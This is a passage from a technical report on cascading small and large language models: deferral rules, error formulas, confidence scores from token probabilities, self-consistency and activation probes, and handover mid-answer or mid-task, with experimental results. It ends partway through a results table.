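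Jitkrittum and colleagues built such a cascade with ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes 119 classes of dog. They trained the larger network on all the dog pictures but only 4% or 2% of the others. When the cascade used a threshold on the smaller network's confidence, it passed many pictures without dogs to the larger network. A rule that also used the larger network's confidence was clearly more accurate. When the larger network had trained on all the pictures, the two rules did about equally well.

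Noisy labels, meaning recorded answers that are wrong or arbitrary, cause a different problem. Suppose that someone chose the recorded answers to 20 of 100 yes-or-no queries by flipping a coin. Both models match a coin flip half the time, so deferring these queries gains nothing. On another 40 queries, p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.9, and on the last 40 both models are almost always right. A threshold that defers 20 queries picks the coin flips, because p₁ is lowest there. Deferring 20 of the queries where p₁ is 0.7 would add four right answers. In the experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small images. Learned rules that avoided deferring queries with extremely low confidence beat the threshold at a wide range of deferral rates.

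The data may also change between training and use. Suppose a help desk trains its models on English messages and then opens in Brazil, where half of the messages are in Portuguese. The small model reports 90% confidence in both languages, but it is right on 90% of the English messages and 50% of the Portuguese ones. The large model is right on 95% and 85%. Because the small model's confidence is the same in both languages, a confidence threshold that defers 50 of 100 messages will defer about 25 from each, and the cascade gains 10 right answers. Deferring all the Portuguese messages would gain 17.5. A rule based on the small model's true accuracy would have deferred the Portuguese messages, but the model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

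Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on 500 images from each common class and 50 from each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers from every class. The larger network did better on the rare classes. A rule trained to predict the difference between the networks sent images from those classes to the larger one and outperformed deferral based on a confidence threshold.

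To train that rule, the designer runs both models on queries with known answers. Each query gets a value of 1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise. A small network then learns to predict this value from the small model's output, so the deployed cascade can decide whether to defer without calling the large model. The network can easily overfit, though. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and the rule fitted its training data but failed on new pictures, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

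Bouchard tried the same idea on language models. In one pair of learned scores, both based on a numerical summary of the prompt and response, the first predicted whether the current model was right and the second predicted the difference between the two models. In two-model cascades, predicting the difference gave larger gains on four of five benchmarks, for example 7.3 points instead of 4.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. However, a score that needs no training, based on how concentrated the model's word probabilities are, did better on two of the five. Learning the difference is worth trying when there are enough labelled queries, but it doesn't reliably beat a simple score.

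### Why difficulty shared by both models wastes calls

A formula in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* shows how much queries like C can hurt a cascade. Let D be the deferral rate, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the small and large models over all queries. Then:

cascade error = (1 − D) × e₁ + D × e₂ + cov₂ − cov₁

The first two terms give the error rate the system would have if it deferred queries at random. The covariance cov₁ measures how well the system finds the small model's errors. It is the share of all queries that the system defers and the small model gets wrong, minus D × e₁, the share expected from random deferral. The covariance cov₂ is the same quantity for the large model's errors.

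Suppose that out of 100 queries the small model gets 20 wrong and the large model gets 10 wrong, and the system defers 30. Random deferral would give an error rate of 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%. If the system instead defers based on the confidence score, the deferred queries include 15 of the small model's 20 errors, so cov₁ is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09. But these queries are hard for the large model too, and it gets 6 of them wrong, so cov₂ is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. The cascade's error rate is therefore 17% + 3% − 9% = 11%, which matches a direct count of 5 errors among the kept queries and 6 among the deferred ones.

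This cascade makes more errors than the large model alone, which makes 10, even though the score flagged three-quarters of the small model's mistakes. If the large model's errors were spread evenly across the queries, only 3 would fall among the deferred ones, and the cascade would make 8 errors, fewer than either model alone. The cascade beats the large model only if the small model makes fewer errors on the queries it keeps than the large model would have made on them. Here the small model makes 5 errors on those queries. The large model would have made 4 in the original example and 7 if its errors were spread evenly.

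Bouchard derived a related formula that averages over every possible deferral rate. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the two models. Let A₁ be the AUROC of the small model's confidence score for its own answers, and A₂ the AUROC of the same score for the large model's answers. Then:

average gain over random deferral = a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

The derivation assigns each query a rank r from 0 (least confident) to 1 (most confident). The cascade defers the query at every deferral rate above r, which is a share 1 − r of all rates. Random deferral defers it half the time on average. If deferral corrects an error, the query adds (1 − r) − ½ = ½ − r to the gain, and if deferral replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the query subtracts the same amount. Averaging over all queries and rewriting the ranks as AUROCs gives the formula.

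Suppose the small model is right on 60% of queries, the large model is right on 80%, and A₁ is 0.8. If A₂ is 0.6, the average gain is 0.24 × 0.3 − 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. If A₂ is 0.8, the gain drops to 2.4 points. If A₂ is 0.95, the gain is zero, so deferring at random would work equally well on average. The score ranks the small model's answers just as accurately in that case, but it does so by finding queries that are hard for both models.

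Bouchard simulated scores that depended increasingly on how many of the other models had answered the query incorrectly. The scores' AUROC for the first model's own answers stayed at 0.9. As the dependence grew, the average gain over random deferral fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On two other benchmarks, deferring by score became worse than deferring at random. The gain fell from 3.9 points to −1.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and from 3.2 to −1.8 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

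Real scores have this weakness to very different degrees. One simple score is the probability of the least likely word in the answer. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.76 for the small model's answers and 0.64 for the large model's, and deferring by this score gained 3.1 points over random deferral. On MATH, the two AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.68, and the gain was only 0.3 points. An operator who measures only how well a score predicts the small model's errors would miss most of this difference. Measuring A₂ as well requires running the large model on a sample of all queries, including those the cascade would not defer.

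### How many models to use

Bouchard's main experiment compared cascades of different lengths, using eight models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and programming. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard searched all possible thresholds to find the best choice of models on half of the queries, then tested that choice on the other half. Bouchard repeated this with 50 random splits.

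Two-model cascades had their largest gains over the best affordable single model on SimpleQA, at 6.2 to 8.2 points.

Part of this gain doesn't depend on the confidence score. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per query, a large one costs 10 cents, and the budget is 6 cents per query. The small model is then the only single model within budget. A cascade that runs the small model on every query and defers half of them at random to the large one costs 1 + 5 = 6 cents per query, and its accuracy is halfway between the two models'. In Bouchard's simulations, two-model cascades still beat the best single model when the score relied heavily on shared difficulty, even though the score did worse than random deferral on three benchmarks under that condition. The confidence scores therefore account for only part of the overall gains of 2.1 to 8.2 points.

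Allowing more than two models seldom helped, and never by more than 0.43 points. The search chose three models for 8% to 89% of budgets, depending on the benchmark, but the advantage usually disappeared on the other half of the queries. A longer cascade has more thresholds, which gives the search more chances to fit noise in the data.

Overfitting doesn't fully explain why a third model adds so little. When Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same queries, which removes that problem, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks. Shared difficulty also limits the gain. With simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only each model's own errors, a third model helped on four benchmarks, by 0.44 to 1.07 points. Those gains disappeared when the scores relied heavily on shared difficulty at the same AUROC. The real scores had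 AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80 for the first model's answers. Changing the spacing of the models' prices made little difference with real scores.

For an operator who does want a longer cascade, Bouchard gives a condition for choosing the thresholds. At the best setting, the last dollar spent on deferral buys the same gain in accuracy at every stage. If deferring the queries just below the first threshold adds three right answers per dollar of later calls, and deferring those just below the second adds only one, the operator should defer more queries at the first stage and fewer at the second. A search based on this condition came within 0.12 points of the exhaustive search's accuracy on new queries.

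These results are averages over many budgets with one pool of models. A third model could still help at a particular budget, or in a pool whose models have very different strengths.

### What an error costs

The choice between a cascade and the large model alone depends on the price of an error. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson add up three costs for each query: the model calls, the waiting time at a price per minute, and the chance of an error multiplied by what an error costs the operator. Leaving out waiting time, a cascade that saves money but makes more errors than the large model is the better choice only if

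price of an error < saving per query ÷ extra errors per query

With the marking prices from the start of the report and a deferral rate of 20%, the cascade costs $0.0051 per query and the large model $0.024, so the cascade saves $0.0189 per query. If the cascade makes one more error per 100 queries than the large model, the break-even price of an error is $0.0189 ÷ 0.01 = $1.89. An operator who would lose more than that from a wrong answer should send every query to the large model. If the cascade makes only one extra error per 1,000 queries, the break-even price rises to $18.90. If it makes no extra errors, the cascade is the better choice however much a wrong answer costs.

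The price of an error is often hard to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson take an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim, which makes an error cost about $333. This figure is surely too low, because it covers only what the doctor might have to pay, not the harm to the patient. But even at $333, one extra error per 100 queries costs $3.33 per query, compared with a saving of about two cents in the marking example.

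One comparison used the hardest MATH questions to test three cascades against their final stage alone, the reasoning model Qwen3 235B-A22B. The break-even price was $0.10 when waiting cost little or nothing, $10 when it cost $0.50 per minute, and $1,000 when it cost $10 per minute. Reasoning models take longer to answer, so a cascade that avoids many calls to them saves time. Qwen3 was cheaper per token than all three first-stage models, so the break-even prices may not carry over to pairs with a wide price gap.

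### A weaker model can be the better first stage

One of the three cascades was an exception to the $0.10 result. Its first stage was Llama 3.1 405B, which did worse on its own than the much smaller Llama 3.3 70B. Even so, this cascade beat Qwen3 used on its own in most of the scenarios, including some in which an error cost $10,000.

Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to how well the model checked itself. Each first-stage model answered the question and then judged whether its answer was correct. The decisions based on Llama 3.1 405B's judgements matched its actual errors most closely, which gave it the highest cov₁.

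A less accurate model can be the better first stage of a cascade if it defers more of its errors. For example, two models each answer 100 queries and defer 25 of them to a larger model. Model X gets 20 of the 100 wrong and defers 10 of those, so 10 errors remain. Model Y gets 25 wrong but defers 21 of those, so only 4 remain. If the larger model gets 5 of the deferred queries wrong in either case, the cascade starting with X makes 15 errors and the one starting with Y makes 9.

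The evidence for this comes from only 250 test questions. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which could make its self-checks look better than they were, although it saw the reference answers only when grading. The explanation also leaves out the large model, because Zellinger and Thomson assume that cov₂ is usually much smaller than cov₁ and judge the first stages by cov₁ alone. Bouchard's results on MATH make that assumption doubtful, because several scores there predicted the larger model's errors almost as well as the small model's. Self-checking may be less affected than Bouchard's word-probability scores, but an operator should measure both cov₁ and cov₂ before choosing a first stage.

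### Savings then and now

FrugalGPT made model cascades well known in 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that it could match GPT-4, then the best model available to them, at up to 98% lower cost. That figure reflects the models and prices of the time.

*RLCascadeRouter* tests FrugalGPT's method with thirteen newer models on ten benchmarks. The method scored 66.36% at a total cost of 124.31, while GPT-5 alone scored 65.12% at 124.81, a small gain in accuracy and a saving of 0.4%. This result is for only one setting, and lower thresholds might have saved more, but it gives no reason to expect savings close to 98% today.

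The paper's proposed system, which chooses the next model separately for each query, did better. At one setting it scored 67.29% at a cost of 85.41, 2.17 points more accurate than GPT-5 and 32% cheaper. It could exploit large differences in the models' strengths. GPT-5 had the highest average of the thirteen models, but it scored 16% on SWE-bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36%. A cascade that always ends with GPT-5 would have the specialist problem on those software tasks, since it would pass hard queries to a model that is worse at them than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

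However, the router's inputs include the name of the benchmark, so it can learn to send SWE-bench tasks to Gemini without using any information about the task itself. Real queries don't come with this label, so the advantage could be smaller in a product.

### When models make the same mistakes

Two models of very different design might make different mistakes, which would make them useful to combine in a cascade. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on grading answers against written criteria. The cheap graders were two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The expensive graders, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were language models that reason before they answer. They cost between 16 and 357 times as much as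 the decision models.

All the graders judged the same 5,003 items with human verdicts, including chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items with graded scales, 84 errors in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these items (96.0%). If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%. This expected share is high because it is based on how often each language model gives the same wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and human label. The language models also repeated 86.5% of Decider's confident errors, against an expected 47.9%.

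Rao and Callison-Burch used the recorded verdicts to work out how cascades would have performed. With these three language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen on the test items. In the main experiment, with thresholds chosen on separate items, cascades starting with Jev did worse than the best single grader on six of nine sets. With more expensive models from the same three companies as the second stage, the largest gain over the best single grader of either price level was still only 1.7 points.

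The cascades still saved a lot of money. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the most accurate language model at less than half its cost, and on the chemistry answers it cost only 6.6% as much. This fits with the finding that Jev's errors were most likely to be shared when it was most confident, because a cascade keeps those verdicts. Keeping a wrong verdict loses no accuracy compared with the large model if the large model would have given the same one. Shared errors therefore prevent a cascade from improving on the large model, but it can still replace most of the large model's work.

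Some of these shared errors may not be errors. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The human verdict on such items is a noisy label, and two models that both differ from it may have read the criterion in the same reasonable way. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. But the models also shared errors on items where all the raters agreed, so noisy labels can't explain all the shared errors.

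On one set, made up of learners' essays, a cascade that started with Decider and deferred to Gemini was 17.4 points more accurate than Gemini alone, because Decider was right on many essays that Gemini graded wrongly. But Decider was already the better grader of these essays. When its questions were put in a different format, Decider alone was more accurate than the cascade, so an operator would have done best not to defer at all.

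## Measuring a language model's confidence in its own answer

The deferral rules described so far need an estimate of p₁, the small model's chance of being right. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability, so the probability of the label it picks can serve as this estimate. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and gives each token its own probability. A short answer therefore has three or four probabilities, and a paragraph has a hundred or more. The designer has to combine these probabilities into a single score that can be compared between answers of different lengths.

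### Combining the token probabilities

Gupta and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Let t₁, t₂, …, tₙ be the probabilities of the n tokens in the answer, each given the query and the tokens before it. Then:

sum score = log t₁ + log t₂ + … + log tₙ

average score = (log t₁ + log t₂ + … + log tₙ) / n

quantile score = the α-quantile of log t₁, log t₂, …, log tₙ

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the logarithm of the product of the token probabilities, which is the model's probability for the whole answer. This score applies Chow's rule most directly to generated text. The average is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The α-quantile is the value that a share α of the token log-probabilities fall at or below, so α = 0 gives the log-probability of the least likely token and α = 0.5 gives the median.

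Here are four answers, without the logarithms, which don't change the order:

| Answer | Product (sum) | Geometric mean (average) | Least likely token (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 tokens at 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B: 30 tokens at 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| C: 29 tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| D: 70 tokens at 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A cascade defers the answers with the lowest scores first. The sum gives D the lowest score because of length bias, since D's tokens are just as likely as B's but there are more of them. The average overcorrects for length. It gives the three-token answer A the lowest score, while C gets a high score of 0.94 even though the name in it is doubtful. Only the minimum gives C the lowest score. The median would be the worst choice here, because the median token in C has a probability of 0.99, the highest of the four answers.

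The minimum token probability is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because a long answer has more chances to contain an unlikely token, and an unlikely token need not be a mistake. Even if a model would state the same fact either way, it may split its probability between "The" and "It" as the first word of the sentence. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting models to abstain, describes distortion by wording and length as a weakness of all scores computed from token probabilities.

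### The FLAN-T5 experiment

Gupta and colleagues tested these scores on FLAN-T5, a family of Google models that are very weak by current standards. The main cascade went from the Base model to the Large one. They measured the area under the deferral curve, which is the cascade's average quality over all deferral rates from 0% to 100%. The table gives the change in this area compared with random deferral, for four of their 17 datasets:

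| Dataset | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule | Learned rule with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% | +12.2% |
| TriviaQA | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% | +19.6% |
| French to English | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% | +2.9% |
| TyDiQA, Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% | +5.0% |

In MNLI, the model classifies how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. The answers average about two tokens but vary in length, so the sum probably depends in part on which label the model chose. On TriviaQA, the sum was worse than chance at finding the questions on which the larger model did better, with an AUROC of 0.31. The percentages make the TriviaQA results look bigger than they are, because both models could answer very few of the questions. The learned rule raised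 the area from about 0.084 to 0.097, or 1.3 more right answers per 100 questions.

For translation, the sum's bias toward deferring long outputs helped in part, because the Base model's longest translations often broke down into repeated phrases. On French-to-English translation, the average did worse than random deferral because it deferred too many short outputs. The model was least certain about the first tokens of a translation, and a short output has few later tokens to raise the average.

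No quantile was best on every dataset. The 0.8 quantile beat the other simple scores on MNLI but was the worst of all on the Swahili questions.

### How the learned rule works

Because the best quantile varied, Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine the quantiles. Its inputs for each answer are the sum, the average and 20 quantiles. Like the rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues, it learns from queries that both models have answered, up to 10,000 per dataset in this experiment. The training label is 1 if the large model is right and the small one is wrong, and 0 otherwise. For translation, the network instead predicts the difference between the two models' scores on BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. Once trained, it needs only the small model's token probabilities.

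Part of its advantage may come from the labels, which, unlike the simple scores, depend on the large model's answers. The labels are cruder than those of Jitkrittum and colleagues, who used −1 for queries that only the small model gets right. Here those queries get a 0, the same as queries that both models get wrong, so the rule can't learn that deferring them replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

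The learned rule did best, or tied for best, on 10 of the 17 datasets. A simple score beat it on the other seven: ANLI-R2, Lambada, SQuAD, Winogrande, and the Finnish, Indonesian and Swahili parts of TyDiQA. Gupta and colleagues call the differences in such cases minimal. That description fits SQuAD, where the best simple score gained 2.2% and the learned rule 2.0%, but not Indonesian (7.4% against 2.2%) or Swahili. The TyDiQA sets had fewer than 4,000 training examples each, and the Swahili test had only 499 questions, so too little training data and chance could both have contributed to the learned rule's weaker results there.

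The rule was also fitted to one dataset at a time, which isn't possible for a product that receives mixed queries. Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, adapted it to a mixture of tasks and found that it did worse than their other baselines. Four of the six researchers on the original study also worked on this one, so they had no obvious reason to understate the rule's performance.

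Another version of the rule uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each token. It adds the small model's final embeddings, averaged over the answer, and the large model's embedding of the first output token, taken from the first layer of its decoder (the half of the model that writes the output). The gain was largest for classification, where the first token often contains most of the answer. On ANLI-R1, the gain rose from 6.6% to 12.5%. However, the system has to run part of the large model on every query to get the large model's embedding. In a model like FLAN-T5, that part includes the whole encoder, which reads the input. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't normally provide such embeddings.

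### Asking the model

The designer can avoid combining token probabilities by prompting the model to assess its own answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes the two usual methods. In the first, the model outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100, with or without reasoning first. In the second, called P(True), the designer gives the model its answer again and has it choose between two labelled options, one of which means that the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to that option's label. The label is a single token, so the designer doesn't have to add or average probabilities across tokens.

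Having the model state its confidence in the same reply as its answer adds a few tokens. Asking for its confidence in a separate question costs more, because the model has to read the query and the answer again. In the marking example from the start of the report, the separate question adds 2,200 input tokens, or $0.00022. This nearly doubles the cost of using the small model but is less than 1% of the cost of a call to the large one.

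The bigger problem is that stated confidence is often a poor guide to correctness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Moslem and Kelleher describe experiments in which stated confidence matched correctness poorly, whether the model gave it with the answer or in a follow-up. Some newer small models do much better. Burleigh's scores, which were all stated confidence, separated right answers from wrong ones well for Claude Haiku 4.5 but much less well for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An operator therefore has to test stated confidence separately for each model.

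There is some evidence that the stated number is more than a guess produced on request. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced the number's source by altering and blocking parts of a model's internal activity. They found that the model gathers information about its confidence from the answer's tokens, stores it at the first position after the answer, and retrieves it when writing the number. The stored information also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Stated confidence can therefore add information to the scores of Gupta and colleagues, even if the model expresses it badly.

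### Agreement between samples

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers match. The self-consistency score is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. If three of five samples give "12", the score is 0.6. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses this score to decide when to send a query to an expert, and also mentions margin-based scores. One such score is the gap between the shares of the two most frequent answers. If the other two samples both give "15", the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If they give "15" and "9", the margin rises to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 because the samples that disagree with "12" are split between two answers.

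Measuring agreement among sampled answers doesn't require access to token probabilities, and it often works better than stated confidence. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it brought a model without confidence training close to one with it. The drawback is that the operator pays for every sample, even on queries that the system doesn't defer.

Counting matches also works only if right answers look the same, and two good summaries of an article are hardly ever identical. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) describes a system that compares meaning instead. It runs several small models once each and measures how similar each pair of answers is in meaning, for instance by turning the answers into vectors and comparing their directions. It then averages each answer's similarity to the others. The highest average is the confidence score,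 and the system returns the answer with that average unless it defers.

Suppose answers X and Y have a similarity of 0.9, Y and Z 0.5, and X and Z 0.4. The average similarity to the other two answers is 0.65 for X, 0.70 for Y and 0.45 for Z. With a threshold of 0.6, the system returns Y, which has the highest average.

Soiffer and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the large model and limited each cascade to 40% of its computing cost:

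| Task | Agreement in meaning | Best token-probability score | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| TriviaQA (questions from memory) | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| News summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English (BLEURT) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |

The differences in the last two rows are tiny. On SQuAD, the cascade beat the large model partly because, even without deferral, choosing the small models' answer closest to the others improved on the individual models. On TriviaQA, agreement did worse than token probabilities. One likely reason is that a weaker model doesn't know many of the facts, so it disagrees even when the strongest small model is right.

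Agreement between different models can be quick, because they can run at the same time. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, who used simple voting on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, describe the cost of k models as

cost = c₀ × k^(1 − ρ)

Here c₀ is the cost of running one model, and ρ measures how far the models run in parallel. Three models cost 3c₀ if run one after another (ρ = 0) and c₀ if run fully in parallel (ρ = 1). The second figure is reasonable for waiting time but not for price, because a provider charges for all three calls. Even so, Kolawole and colleagues report average prices 2 to 25 times lower than those of earlier language-model cascades, including FrugalGPT and AutoMix. Small models can be so much cheaper than large ones that running several adds little to the bill.

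Kolawole and colleagues also expect agreement to help in the three situations where Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence fails. This is doubtful when the large model is a specialist. If it is an expert on dogs and poor at everything else, disagreement between small models about a picture of a bridge doesn't indicate that the large model will do worse than they do. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, found that graders shared errors.

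### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. Zhang and colleagues used probes to decide when to abstain. Most probes are linear, which means they add up the activations, each multiplied by a learned weight. The model already computes the activations when it answers, so a probe adds negligible computation. However, the operator needs access to the activations, which in practice requires an open model, and a set of queries with known answers to train the probe.

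A probe can predict whether a model will succeed before the model has written anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues took activations from the last few positions of the prompt, where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. They used separate data to choose the best combination of layer and position. The table shows how well the probes predicted success in mathematics. The comparison score uses only the words in the question. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model with an adjustable amount of reasoning. Its results are for the most common of five answers, while the first two rows are for a single answer.

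| Model | Accuracy | Linear probe (AUROC) | Words in the question (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The probe became less reliable as the model reasoned more. This makes sense, because a long chain of reasoning can succeed or fail in ways that the model's state before the first word doesn't determine. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information was present in a form that a linear probe can't use. The trend is a concern because current models often reason at length.

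The same activations were better at predicting how hard students find a problem than how often the model would solve it. On problems from a school mathematics competition, the rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. A system that defers questions people find hard may therefore defer many that the model can solve.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes in a router that chose among three models, with GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, it matched the best option's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. Each model needs its own probe, so every model in the pool has to process the question before the router can choose. This costs little for a short mathematics problem but could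 be expensive for a long contract.

Results for programming are similar. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting from hidden states whether a program will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. But prompt length is a weak baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a stronger one. Its probe read the activations 48 tokens into the model's reasoning and reached 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens as text. A fine-tuned language model given the text did better than the simple classifier, and the paper concludes that probes on activations do not outperform every method that uses the visible text. A probe may still require less compute, because it doesn't need a second language model.

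*HARISSA* (2026), a system that picks a model size for each query on a user's own device, uses one probe before the model answers and another afterwards, and the second predicts correctness better. The system also trains the model so that its correctness is easier to read from its activations. Without this training, accuracy on two sets of medical questions was lower, by 2.5 points on MedQA and 5.5 points on MedMCQA, although the training had barely changed the answers.

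The main risk with a probe is that the kind of query will change. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) discusses work from the previous year in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual question, but failed on very different ones. Terven and colleagues' selector had the same problem when they moved it from quiz questions to search queries. Operators using a probe should regularly check it on a sample of recent queries and retrain it when the queries change.

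### Training the small model for its place in a cascade

The methods above take the small model as it is. Wang and colleagues changed its training instead, so that it would spend less effort on text that is beyond both models. In ordinary training, the model pays a penalty of −log t for each token of the correct answer, where t is the probability it gave that token. Cascade-aware training adds a switch α to each penalty:

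loss = −(α₁ log t₁ + α₂ log t₂ + … + αₙ log tₙ)

The switch αᵢ is 1 if either the small or the large model's top prediction for token i is correct, and 0 if both are wrong. Suppose the correct answer gives a painter's birthplace and year of birth. If the large model predicts the birthplace correctly and neither model predicts the year, the small model trains on the birthplace but not the year. Because the small model still trains on tokens that only the large model gets right, it doesn't learn to leave those tokens to the large model.

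The experiments used two of Google's PaLM 2 models, Gecko and Otter, with the average token log-probability as the confidence score. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the cascade was about 2 percentage points more accurate for the same amount of computation. The reduction in computation at equal accuracy is less clear, because the paper reports it as 13% in one place and 50% in another. The method adds no computation when answering a query, but the large model has to process all the training data once. The operator must also be able to train the small model, and would probably need to repeat the work after replacing the large one.

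### Handing over in the middle of an answer

A cascade normally waits for the small model to finish. If the answer is going badly, the remaining tokens are wasted, so it may be better to stop early. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, worked out when to do this. Let b be the current estimate of the chance that the small model's finished answer will be right, and m the cost of the tokens it has yet to write. As before, p₂ is the large model's chance of being right and c the cost of calling it, with all costs measured in errors. Then:

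expected cost of finishing = m + (1 − b)

expected cost of handing over = c + (1 − p₂)

Handing over is better when b < p₂ − c + m. At the last token, m is zero and the condition becomes the rule from the previous section, which defers when p₂ − p₁ > c.

The rule compares handing over now with finishing the whole answer, and ignores the option of waiting for a few more tokens before deciding. Shaikh demonstrated this flaw in a simulation with p₂ = 0.9, c = 0.15 and answers of 40 tokens that cost 0.002 each. After the first token, the remaining 39 tokens would cost m = 0.078, so the threshold is 0.828. The small model is right only 60% of the time, so b starts well below the threshold, and the system hands over 62% of the queries after a single token.

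Shaikh calculated the thresholds backwards from the last token, where no further information can arrive. They were 0.02 to 0.08 for most of the answer and 0.75 at the end, so the system gives up early only on answers that are almost certainly wrong. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.0%, and average computation fell from 0.129 to 0.111.

The test on real models used a simpler rule with one fixed threshold. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B attempted 257 short programming tasks and could hand over to the 7B version, which started from scratch. The estimate b came from running averages of three measures of the small model's certainty about each token. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so a system that stops early decides on weaker evidence.

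The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks by itself and the large one 80.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of the tasks to the large model, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer, and solved 74.7%. It would have solved about 69% if it had handed over the same share at random. The two models together wrote 0.98 times as many tokens as the small model alone, while a cascade that waited for complete answers wrote 1.41 times as many and solved 75.0%.

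In these figures, a token from the 7B model counts the same as one from the 1.5B model. If a large-model token costs five times as much and the answers are all about equally long, the early handover costs roughly two and a half times as much as the small model alone, still less than the ordinary cascade, which costs about three times as much. The result comes from a single benchmark and one pair of models. Shaikh found that 43 of the small model's 97 failures were on tasks that the large model failed too, so even with a perfect handover rule, the two models would have solved only 83.3% of the tasks.

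### Handing over an unfinished task

This decision is harder with agents, which work in many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. By the time an agent gets into trouble, it has a long history and a half-changed set of files, and the system has to decide how much of this to pass to the larger model.

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested several options on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One pair of models was Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and the other was GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The table covers the runs that were long enough for a switch to take place:

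| Method | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
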